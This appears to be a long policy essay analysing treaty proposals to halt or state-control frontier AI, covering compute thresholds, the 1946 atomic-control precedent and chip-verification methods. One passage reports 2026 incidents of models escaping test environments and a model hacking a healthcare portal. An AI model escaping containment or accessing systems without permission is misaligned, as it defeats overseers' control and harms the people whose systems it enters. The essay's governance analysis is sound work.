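# Keeping AI Safe by Treaty and Secret State-Run Development: The Argument, the Verification Problem and the Trade-Offs

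## What is being proposed, and the argument for it

Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence is too dangerous for companies to build, and for the public to use, on ordinary commercial terms, and want states to take control of it. Their proposals combine four measures in various ways. A treaty could stop AI development above a set level. Governments could restrict civilian access, meaning the ability of companies, researchers and the public to use, study or build the most capable models of the day, known as frontier models. One government, or several jointly, could own or direct any development that continues. This state-run project could also be kept secret.

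Most of the advocates worry most about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to align such a system, that is, to make it pursue what humans want, before they build it. They report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They also list biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance as dangers that come from people. Handing a model to a careful owner makes sense if the danger is that malicious people may use it, but a change of owner does not remove the danger of a model that nobody can control.

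### How companies make frontier models

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of them in the largest models. During training, engineers feed the model data, and an automated procedure adjusts every weight slightly to improve the output, repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Scher and colleagues stress that because no one wrote the weights, no one can tell from them why a model acted as it did or insert a goal by hand. The weights are also just a file, so anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the training.

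The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip usually used as a unit of computing power, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and perhaps half that in a real run. At the lower rate, one H100 would need about 250 years to train such a model, and a thousand would need about three months. A run a hundred times larger would need a hundred thousand chips to finish in the same three months.

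Training AI requires specialised chips rather than ordinary processors. These chips perform thousands of multiplications side by side, and they need fast links between them because they must pool their results after each round of adjustments before starting the next. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few firms can make such chips. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced ones, mostly to Nvidia's designs, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The data centres that house the chips draw as much power as small cities.

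Treaty proposals rest on these physical facts, but there are two complications. The same chips do both training and inference, so knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. Algorithms also improve, so a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Miotti himself, writing in Persuasion, expects that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small for anyone to monitor.

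### Four measures that can exist apart

People often speak of "locking AI down" as if it were one policy. Four cases pull the measures apart.

| Case | Treaty limit on development | Restricted civilian access | State-run project | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt treaty with no project | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Open multinational laboratory | No | No | Yes | No |
| Private model for vetted users only | No | Yes | No | No |
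| Wartime weapons laboratory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A halt treaty is an agreement among states to stop AI development above a set level until agreed conditions are met. MIRI's draft agreement is a halt treaty with no provision for a state project. The table entry is "partly" because under such treaties civilians do not get the stronger models that companies would otherwise have built, but neither do officials, and existing applications stay available.

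The usual model for an open laboratory is CERN, the European particle physics centre. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists CERN among the institutions that AI proposals borrow from. Governments would sign an agreement to found such a laboratory, but the agreement need not forbid anyone else's work, and the laboratory could publish everything it found.

A company can restrict access to a model without state involvement. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's capacity for cyberattack. Companies can also restrict access by offering a model only to customers they have vetted. Anthropic's decision was public, so the project was not secret. The Trump administration later used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and from Fable 5, the scaled-back public version of Mythos. It did so without a treaty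 or a government laboratory.

The wartime case is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in tight secrecy. The US government started the project and oversaw all of it, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* emphasises, and no treaty bound it.

The measures also have different advocates, some of whom oppose one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats an international halt and a US national project as separate scenarios, alongside light-touch regulation and a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Gibbons (2026) recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme in 2024. The commission wanted the programme so that the US could race to advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of a halt treaty's purpose.

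### The starting assumption

Everyone who supports any of these measures assumes that ordinary regulation of private developers, through licences, tests before release and liability for damage, would leave too much of the danger in place.

Scher and colleagues argue that regulators, like the companies, do not know how to align a superintelligence, so a licensing office would have no sound test to apply. They also point out that one country's rules bind only that country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Miotti adds in Persuasion that even a scientist who solved the alignment problem could not stop another company from going ahead without the solution.

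The events of 2026 strengthened the case. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that advanced models had got out of their test environments and gone where they had no permission to go, and in September news came that an OpenAI model had hacked into Medicare, the Australian government's healthcare portal. The Romanian news site Digi24, in *Norocul se poate epuiza*, summarising an analysis from Foreign Affairs, observes that the incidents have so far done no large-scale harm. The incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain what they build, but much weaker evidence for state ownership, because a government laboratory testing the same models would face the same problem. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* notes that state control did not prevent nuclear accidents, and doubts that regulation or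 international cooperation would do much for AI safety. That doubt goes too far, because we cannot tell from a record of accidents under state control how many there would have been without it.

*Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a September 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, denies the assumption most forcefully. It argues that the restraint already exists. Leading laboratories have held back models since April for fear of lawsuits, and the US executive branch has reviewed proposed releases since June, twice heavy-handedly. The column adds that the technology has spread beyond any one country's control, and that advanced Chinese models that anyone may download will soon run on hardware costing less than $300,000. It concludes that the world needs commercial laboratories to keep working, if only to learn what is coming.

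The first half of this is right about products, because fear of lawsuits gives a company a strong reason not to sell something harmful. But it has less effect on the company's own test systems, where the 2026 incidents began. The second half supports a treaty, since American regulation alone achieves little if capable models spread whatever Washington does. That spread would probably also make a treaty hard to enforce. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

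### Seven premises

Suppose the assumption holds. The full proposal, with all four measures, still needs seven further things to be true.

1. *States can define the forbidden activity.* A ban on superintelligence is useless until it names something that inspectors can measure before the superintelligence exists.
2. *Other parties can detect violations in time.* They must find a covert project, one that breaks the agreement and hides from the other parties, before it produces the thing that the treaty exists to prevent.
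3. *States will join, and will enforce the rules.* That includes the states that are behind and would like to catch up.
4. *Governments can restrict civilian access at tolerable cost.* The cost includes medicines and tools that nobody develops, and research that outsiders can no longer do.
5. *State control is safer than what it replaces.* The comparison is with companies as they actually behave, under whatever regulation they would otherwise face.
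6. *Secrecy helps more than it harms.* It may keep weights from thieves, and it also keeps mistakes from critics.
7. *The custodian deserves trust.* The custodian is whoever holds and runs the development that the rules still permit.

A halt treaty needs premises 1 to 4. It doesn't need the others unless it exempts a state's project. A secret state project needs premises 4 to 7. If it is to be the only project of its kind, it also needs premise 1, because a government that forbids companies to compete with it must define what it forbids. A treaty and an exclusive state project therefore both require a workable definition and a burden that civilians can bear. A secret project can proceed without other states' consent or a way to detect violations, but it then adds another competitor to the race it was meant to end.

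The case for combining the measures is also weaker because it depends on more premises than the case for either one alone. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21%, compared with 41% for the treaty's four and 33% for the project's five. Nobody has measured these probabilities, the premises are not independent, and most of them are matters of degree. Still, a person can find each premise plausible and have good reason to doubt the argument as a whole.

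A halt treaty also conflicts directly with a secret state project, because a government that pursues both asks other states to trust inspections while it hides exactly the sort of site that inspectors would look for.

### The precedent of 1946

The United States once proposed international ownership of a dangerous technology, atomic energy, when it alone had the bomb. The proposal drew on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a board of consultants wrote for the State Department. The board first looked for a system of inspection that would let nations keep their atomic industries if they promised not to make bombs. It gave up on this because peaceful and military production follow the same path for much of the way, which leaves an inspector with little evidence of what a nation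 intends. The report cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have had to know as much as the operators while spending their careers looking for bad faith.

They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and do the weapons research too. Nations could keep power stations and ordinary laboratories. Any nationally owned enrichment plant would then be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a further precaution, which was to spread the Authority's plants across countries in a "strategic balance" so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

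All this depended on uranium being indispensable. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. In an AI treaty, chips take the place of uranium, but every improvement in algorithms makes the problem a little harder by reducing the need for chips.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Baruch Plan abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters and provided for swift punishment of violators. It also required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, while the Americans would hand over their bombs only at the end. Accounts differ on how much of the ownership idea survived. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes an authority that would own all uranium mining and enrichment, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch left mining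 and refining to private industry. The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, under which states would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and the veto would stay. In the final vote that December, ten members supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for any of several reasons. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and were in no hurry to bargain it away; the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most of them. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb.

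### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of the argument for controlling AI draws on this history, and many scholars object to the comparison. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, lists the common objections: nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, AI is digital and hard to detect, private firms lead its development, and experts disagree about the risks. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more warheads once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas nobody can see a comparable plateau for AI. According to the analysis in Digi24, AI has had no Hiroshima, so leaders must ask the public to accept controls against a danger that remains abstract.

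Hatz replies that much of this literature does not depend on AI being like nuclear weapons. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful, and the plans of 1946 show that governments will sometimes consider measures that look absurd in calmer years. That seems right, but the nuclear record cannot show that controlling chips would work, because chips differ from uranium. Its warnings apply better to AI, because the quarrel over who disclosed first and the fear of what inspectors would learn came from rivalry between states and would arise over any decisive technology. According to Homeland Security News Wire, China has already interpreted recent calls for an AI slowdown much as Moscow interpreted the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to lock in an American lead.

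Gibbons objects more sharply in *War on the Rocks* that the analogy is steering policy off course. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and it could kill vast numbers of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company also decides more or less alone whether to release a model, but the harm comes later, when users turn it to malicious ends. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, so a policy that copies nuclear command can miss the decision that matters most. Gibbons does keep one part of the comparison, the danger of leaving so much to a single person. Restricting civilian access would take some of these decisions away from company heads, but a secret state project could hand them to an equally small circle of officials, and outsiders would know less about what those officials had decided.

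## What a treaty would forbid and permit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans superintelligence outright, which it defines as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition can't serve as a test, because a model that met it would already be beyond regulation. The operative articles therefore limit the computation used in a training run and the number of chips in one place, and restrict some kinds of research. One clause treats any unauthorised development beyond these limits as a banned attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal board took the same approach in 1946 when it proposed to treat every national enrichment plant as a violation.

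### The terms of the MIRI draft

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would start with only those two members and could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would sit below the council, and its director-general could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

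An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a broader council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which would decide most matters by majority. The later draft gives up that breadth to secure the participation of the United States and China, without which no agreement would work, but both countries must agree before any rule can be tightened for more than a month.

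The rules on training divide runs by size:

- *Above 10^24 FLOP*, the draft prohibits training.
- *Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP*, a developer must report the run in advance and open all its code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
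- *Below 10^22 FLOP*, anyone may train without asking.

A tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. The technical body can make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The draft contradicts itself about the middle band. The article requires approval, but the commentary beneath it describes a system that requires only reporting. The commentary may be left over from the earlier version, in which 30 days' silence from the agency counted as consent. The difference matters a great deal to universities, because the article would let a Chinese inspector stop an American university's experiment, and vice versa.

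Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, in one place or joined by a fast network, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared and opened to monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to arrange this. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but small clusters might have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and reach half their peak speed, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the reporting rule, at 10^22 FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to break the ban, at 10^24. A hundred chips would need only four months to break the ban. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take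 to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher set the limit at eight chips. The published draft describes all its numbers as best guesses.

### Where the thresholds fall

The ban is stricter than it may look. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They deliberately set the limit slightly below that summer's leading models to leave a margin for better algorithms. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), shows that existing laws set much higher thresholds.

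| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies at this level |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: inspection and approval begin |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: limit on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on training |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: presumption of "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 | President Biden's 2023 executive order: duty to report |
| 8 × 10^26 | Three months' training on 100,000 H100s, at the speed the MIRI draft assumes |

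A company with 100,000 H100s would reach the MIRI limit in under three hours. The limit is below the current frontier, so nobody could lawfully train a new general-purpose model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what its members already had. But the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships, while the AI draft lets everyone keep the models they have.

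### The models that already exist

That permission makes the treaty much easier to accept, since people could go on using the AI services they know. It is also partly unavoidable, because developers have published the weights of many strong models and no government can recall those copies. The limit on post-training is meant to stop people from improving these models much.

The permission to use existing models freely depends on Scher and colleagues' judgement that, as of August 2025, simply running those models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much. Their July 2026 version, published in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI, still describes the agreement as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. A month later, Barnett, a co-author, set out what would change that in *The Closing Window* (2026), which calls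 a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, if it can substantially help to develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Free use of existing models is safe only while none of them meets any of these tests.

That is hard to maintain by the end of 2026. Mythos and the year's escapes from test environments fall short of catastrophe, but Barnett's definition also covers models that could speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that technology companies already said AI wrote a substantial share of their code. A treaty signed now would also protect much stronger models than one signed in 2025, because the draft sets no upper limit on what counts as an existing model.

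If a dangerous model exists, the treaty must also control inference, and the 16-chip allowance becomes a loophole. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest open models occupy about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold such a model. Governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters and either look for forbidden uses or restrict chips to an approved list of models. Deleting the dangerous model would not solve the problem, since its owner could never prove to a rival that no copy remained. The clause that keeps current AI available therefore needs rewriting before anyone could sign the draft, probably as a list of named models rather than a general permission.

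### Two other designs

The 10^24 figure is older than the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), proposed a moratorium at the same level and regulation from 10^21 FLOP upwards. That treaty would have banned both soldiers and civilians from developing, possessing or using models above the limit. In 2023 this would have affected few models. Two years later it would have banned dozens, including some that anybody could download, so the same clause today would require governments to confiscate files rather than supervise data centres.

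The 2023 text also counts only 32-bit operations, so read literally, it would miss most of the arithmetic in a training run that uses 16-bit or 8-bit formats. The MIRI draft closes this loophole by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Miotti's text also bans "human-level" AI outright, which it defines as AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Many people would already apply that description to the models of 2026, and others would dispute it. Numerical limits are meant to avoid such disputes.

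Scholefield and colleagues prefer a *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which uses compute only to determine which models are audited. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a compute threshold, and developers would have to submit models above it to audits. The institutes would examine each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to pause that model's development. The rules would ideally cover military models too. Unlike several earlier proposals, the treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the plan, aimed it mainly at loss of control and left mass unemployment and other slower harms for later work.

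This design rightly targets dangerous models and spares the rest, but nobody can yet reliably tell which models are dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a test's wording can alter its result, and they quote the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. A model that fails to show a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well in a biology examination may still be no help to a would-be poisoner. Testers will therefore often be unsure, and the proposal does not settle what happens then. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, yet it requires a pause only when they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes.

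An audit in the middle of training may also come too late, because the model already exists. If the auditors find it dangerous, somebody may steal it or quietly keep it. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit a model's abilities than the compute used to train it, but they chose compute because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. If even one dangerous model is unacceptable, a crude limit that applies before training is better than a more accurate one that applies once the model exists. People who expect warning signs and time to respond would give up much less by choosing the conditional treaty.

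### How a fixed limit erodes

Compute is a poor measure of danger for several reasons. A large model that only steers cars may use more compute than a small model that is good at designing viruses, which is why the draft makes exceptions for harmless uses. A finished model can also do better if it runs for longer on each problem, as "reasoning" models do, and this adds nothing to the training total. The MIRI definition counts only computation that adjusts a model's weights, so the FLOP limit excludes the computation a strong model uses to write training material for a weaker one. The list of approved techniques could still forbid that practice.

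The main problem with a fixed compute limit is that algorithms keep improving. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today, the treaty's limit, would take about 3 × 10^22 in five years. A run far below the limit would then produce a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, the permitted 16 chips could finish that run in 23 days instead of two years. A run just under the limit would produce a model that takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP today.

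In general, if the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, it stands at 10^24 ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years. Small differences in *g* matter a great deal:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after five years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s after five years | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10^22 | 23 days | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^21 | 3 days | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 10^19 | 11 minutes | 2 |

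The last column shows when a run that nobody needs to report could produce the ability. Scher and colleagues use the 3-fold rate, a standard estimate from 2024. Barnett gives a range from 3-fold to 60-fold, and at 60-fold the last column would show just over one year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability to compare how much compute models of equal ability had used. Their central estimate was about 10-fold a year, but the plausible range ran from 2-fold to 400-fold, and they warned against relying on the central estimate. The 10-fold row therefore cannot support a confident projection five years ahead. Still, a treaty meant to last for decades cannot rely on a number whose meaning may change this fast.

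The best evidence that a compute limit could last longer than the table implies is probably in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The paper attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run: the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If most gains appear only in very large runs, a cap on size would also hold back much of the progress that erodes the cap, and small runs would improve more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But this evidence comes from years in which companies were making their runs several times larger every year, and nobody has seen what researchers would discover if the law limited them to small runs.

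Both the MIRI draft and Miotti's treaty would lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and Miotti's provides for a yearly conference in Geneva to do it. Under the MIRI draft, any lasting reduction needs both American and Chinese consent, so a deadlock would leave the threshold unchanged while better algorithms allowed more capable AI to be built beneath it. The chip allowance would also have to shrink. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, an allowance of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and less than one after three, at which point the treaty would cover hardware in private homes. Scher and colleagues conclude that no tolerable inspection system could keep up for more than a few years, so they would restrict research on the algorithms.

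### Restricted research

The MIRI draft restricts work on training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs. It also restricts methods of spreading a training run across many sites, research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. A division of the technical body would sort this work into *controlled* research, which governments monitor, and *banned* research, which they must prevent. The draft also prohibits helping with banned research, which includes funding, publishing and teaching it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

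Scher and colleagues don't claim to have a settled definition. Theirs depends mostly on the words "significantly" and "dramatically", and the division may reinterpret or revise the categories as conditions change. Suppose a team training a model to predict the shapes of proteins finds a way to halve the cost of training. Its purpose was medical, but the method may work just as well for a chatbot. The team could not have known that its research would become illegal, and if it publishes before asking, nobody can withdraw the idea.

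The draft treaty is inconsistent on a central question, which is what kinds of algorithmic improvement to ban. The article restricts improvements to training methods, while the commentary would extend the ban to algorithms that make a finished model perform better. The definitions explicitly exclude prompting, or phrasing instructions to a model, yet the commentary elsewhere warns that a new way of prompting might make an old model much more capable. Including prompting in the ban would affect nearly everyone who uses AI, but leaving it out would permit some of the progress the ban is meant to stop.

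American law offers a shaky precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule on the principle. In the 2025 talk, Scher accepts that the doctrine may be unconstitutional, and calls a ban on AI research only "a little crazy" given what governments already forbid. The precedent shows that a democracy can try such restrictions, but the design of a bomb is a much narrower subject than the mathematics of learning from data, which statisticians and engineers use for many other purposes.

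The list of approved techniques partly avoids this problem. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors need only check that the code uses nothing outside the list, not decide whether somebody has done forbidden research. This rule is workable, so the argument's first premise, that states can define the forbidden activity, holds fairly well for training and for large collections of chips, but poorly for research. The vagueness of the research rule matters because, without limits on research, the FLOP threshold loses its meaning within a few years. Even with a perfect definition, it would be unclear how anyone could detect a breach by a few people working at a blackboard.

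### Ending the restrictions

Most proposed halts are meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a mature science of alignment with a record of success over many years, expert agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. They leave the details open and expect meeting these conditions could take decades. Miotti would let an international agency lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build the banned systems safely.

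Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such conditions could work in a real treaty. Meeting a *relaxation condition* would raise the compute limit by a step, and meeting a *termination condition* would end the agreement permanently. Past treaties offer little guidance, because none of the arms-control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, defined a success that would end the agreement. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

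Finke judges possible conditions for ending the ban by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether they have worked before. The first two criteria conflict. A fixed expiry date is perfectly clear but unrelated to safety, and developers could spend the waiting period preparing to race as soon as it ends. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to observe, but good behaviour by weak models is little evidence of how strong ones will behave, and someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts disagree most about how much of it would be enough.

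A deeper obstacle to accuracy follows from MIRI's own account of the problem. Scher and colleagues believe that an alignment method must work the first time on a system powerful enough to take over, because a failure would leave nobody able to correct it. But the treaty would forbid training strong models, so researchers would build up their years of success on weak ones. The proposed condition could therefore be met without showing whether a method works on a system that powerful. Raising the limit gradually, as Finke envisages, would narrow the gap between the models tested and such a system by letting researchers test each method on slightly stronger models, although some final step would remain untested.

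Somebody must decide when the conditions have been met. A council of scientists might know the most, but governments may weigh unemployment or military advantage differently, and few would sign a treaty that left the decision entirely to the council. Finke recommends a compromise in which the restrictions would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

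The rule for deadlock matters more than the list of conditions. The MIRI agreement has no end date and can be changed only by consensus of the council, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force forever. A government that was behind in AI might do so for its own advantage long after the danger had passed, and the world would go without whatever medicines and prosperity safe AI could have brought. Finke's treaty has the opposite problem because disagreement eventually ends it. Companies with a lot to gain would then only need to prevent agreement, or to satisfy the letter of a condition and press for release.

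If the danger is extinction, a fatal release is a worse error than an excessive delay, which harms people who needed the benefits sooner but can still be corrected. That argues for continuing the restrictions by default, but not for a ban with no realistic way out, because a government that sees no lawful end to the treaty has more reason to leave it or cheat.

The proposals disagree in the same way about withdrawal. Finke would let a state withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The fastest builder of a frontier data centre took about that long, and Finke argues that members must be able to respond if an outsider starts one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would remove the right to withdraw. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

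## How compliance could be verified

Even if the United States and China agreed on every number in the MIRI draft, neither could rely on the other's word. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules. The argument's second premise is that verification can work in time.

For the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the task into four checks. Everyone who owns or uses a large collection of AI chips would first declare, in confidence, what they own and what they use it for. Inspectors would then confirm that:

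- the declared work happened as described;
- that work obeys the rules;
- known data centres do no undeclared work;
- no undeclared data centres exist.

A violator needs to evade only one check and will choose the weakest. Suppose three of the checks would each catch a violation 90% of the time, but the search for hidden data centres would catch one only 30% of the time. The chance of catching a careful violator would then be about 30%, and better inspections at known sites would hardly raise it.

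All four checks track computing power because it is the easiest input to AI to count. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses.

Baker and colleagues consider only large projects, which run thousands of advanced chips for months, whereas the MIRI draft regulates any cluster above 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues chose the higher threshold partly because 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s. At that ratio, the MIRI limit is equivalent to about 50 gaming cards. To enforce a limit of tens of AI chips, inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had secretly built a cluster of gaming cards. Methods that work well for large projects may therefore fail at the MIRI draft's threshold.

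### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the most promising methods into six layers. Each layer relies on one kind of evidence and covers all four checks, so a complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance with a treaty on its own.

| Layer | What would reveal a violation | Access it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own signed records of their work | Control over the chips' basic software | Whether somebody has broken the chips' security |
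| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Devices on the cables inside a data centre | Work whose traffic bypasses the taps |
| Physical sensors | More power or time than the declared work needs | Meters on the equipment, and trusted chips to re-run samples | Small amounts of hidden work |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from employees | Regular private contact with staff | Violations that only a few loyal people know about |
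| Interviews | Contradictions between employees, or with the declarations | The right to question staff | Whether a consistent story is true |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources, hacked systems | No permission | Proof that a sceptical third country would accept |

With several layers of verification, one layer can catch a violation that another misses. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it only about 3% of the time. But the layers are only partly independent, so six of them probably provide less protection than six independent layers would. For example, a government that confined a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work at once.

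### Following chips from the factory

A treaty could start counting chips at the factories that make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain why only a few factories matter. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that these chips need.

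Inspectors would record each chip's identity when it left the production line, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its arrival at a declared data centre. A registry would list its owner and location. Inspectors would then check random samples of registered chips, and each chip would stay subject to these checks until its owner took it out of use and destroyed it. China would have to accept the same monitoring of its own chip factories, and the MIRI draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Factories for frontier chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret.

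This full chain of custody is still a proposal, and it would not account for the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of them, but it had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest and leave around a million unexplained. Governments could do better than Epoch, which worked from public sources, because they can demand sales records.

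American export controls are already a testing ground for verification. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten methods that the United States could start using within about a year. The most technically interesting one uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within ten milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and in practice closer, because signals travel more slowly through optical fibre.

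Researchers have prototyped a basic version of location checks on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for this industry. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

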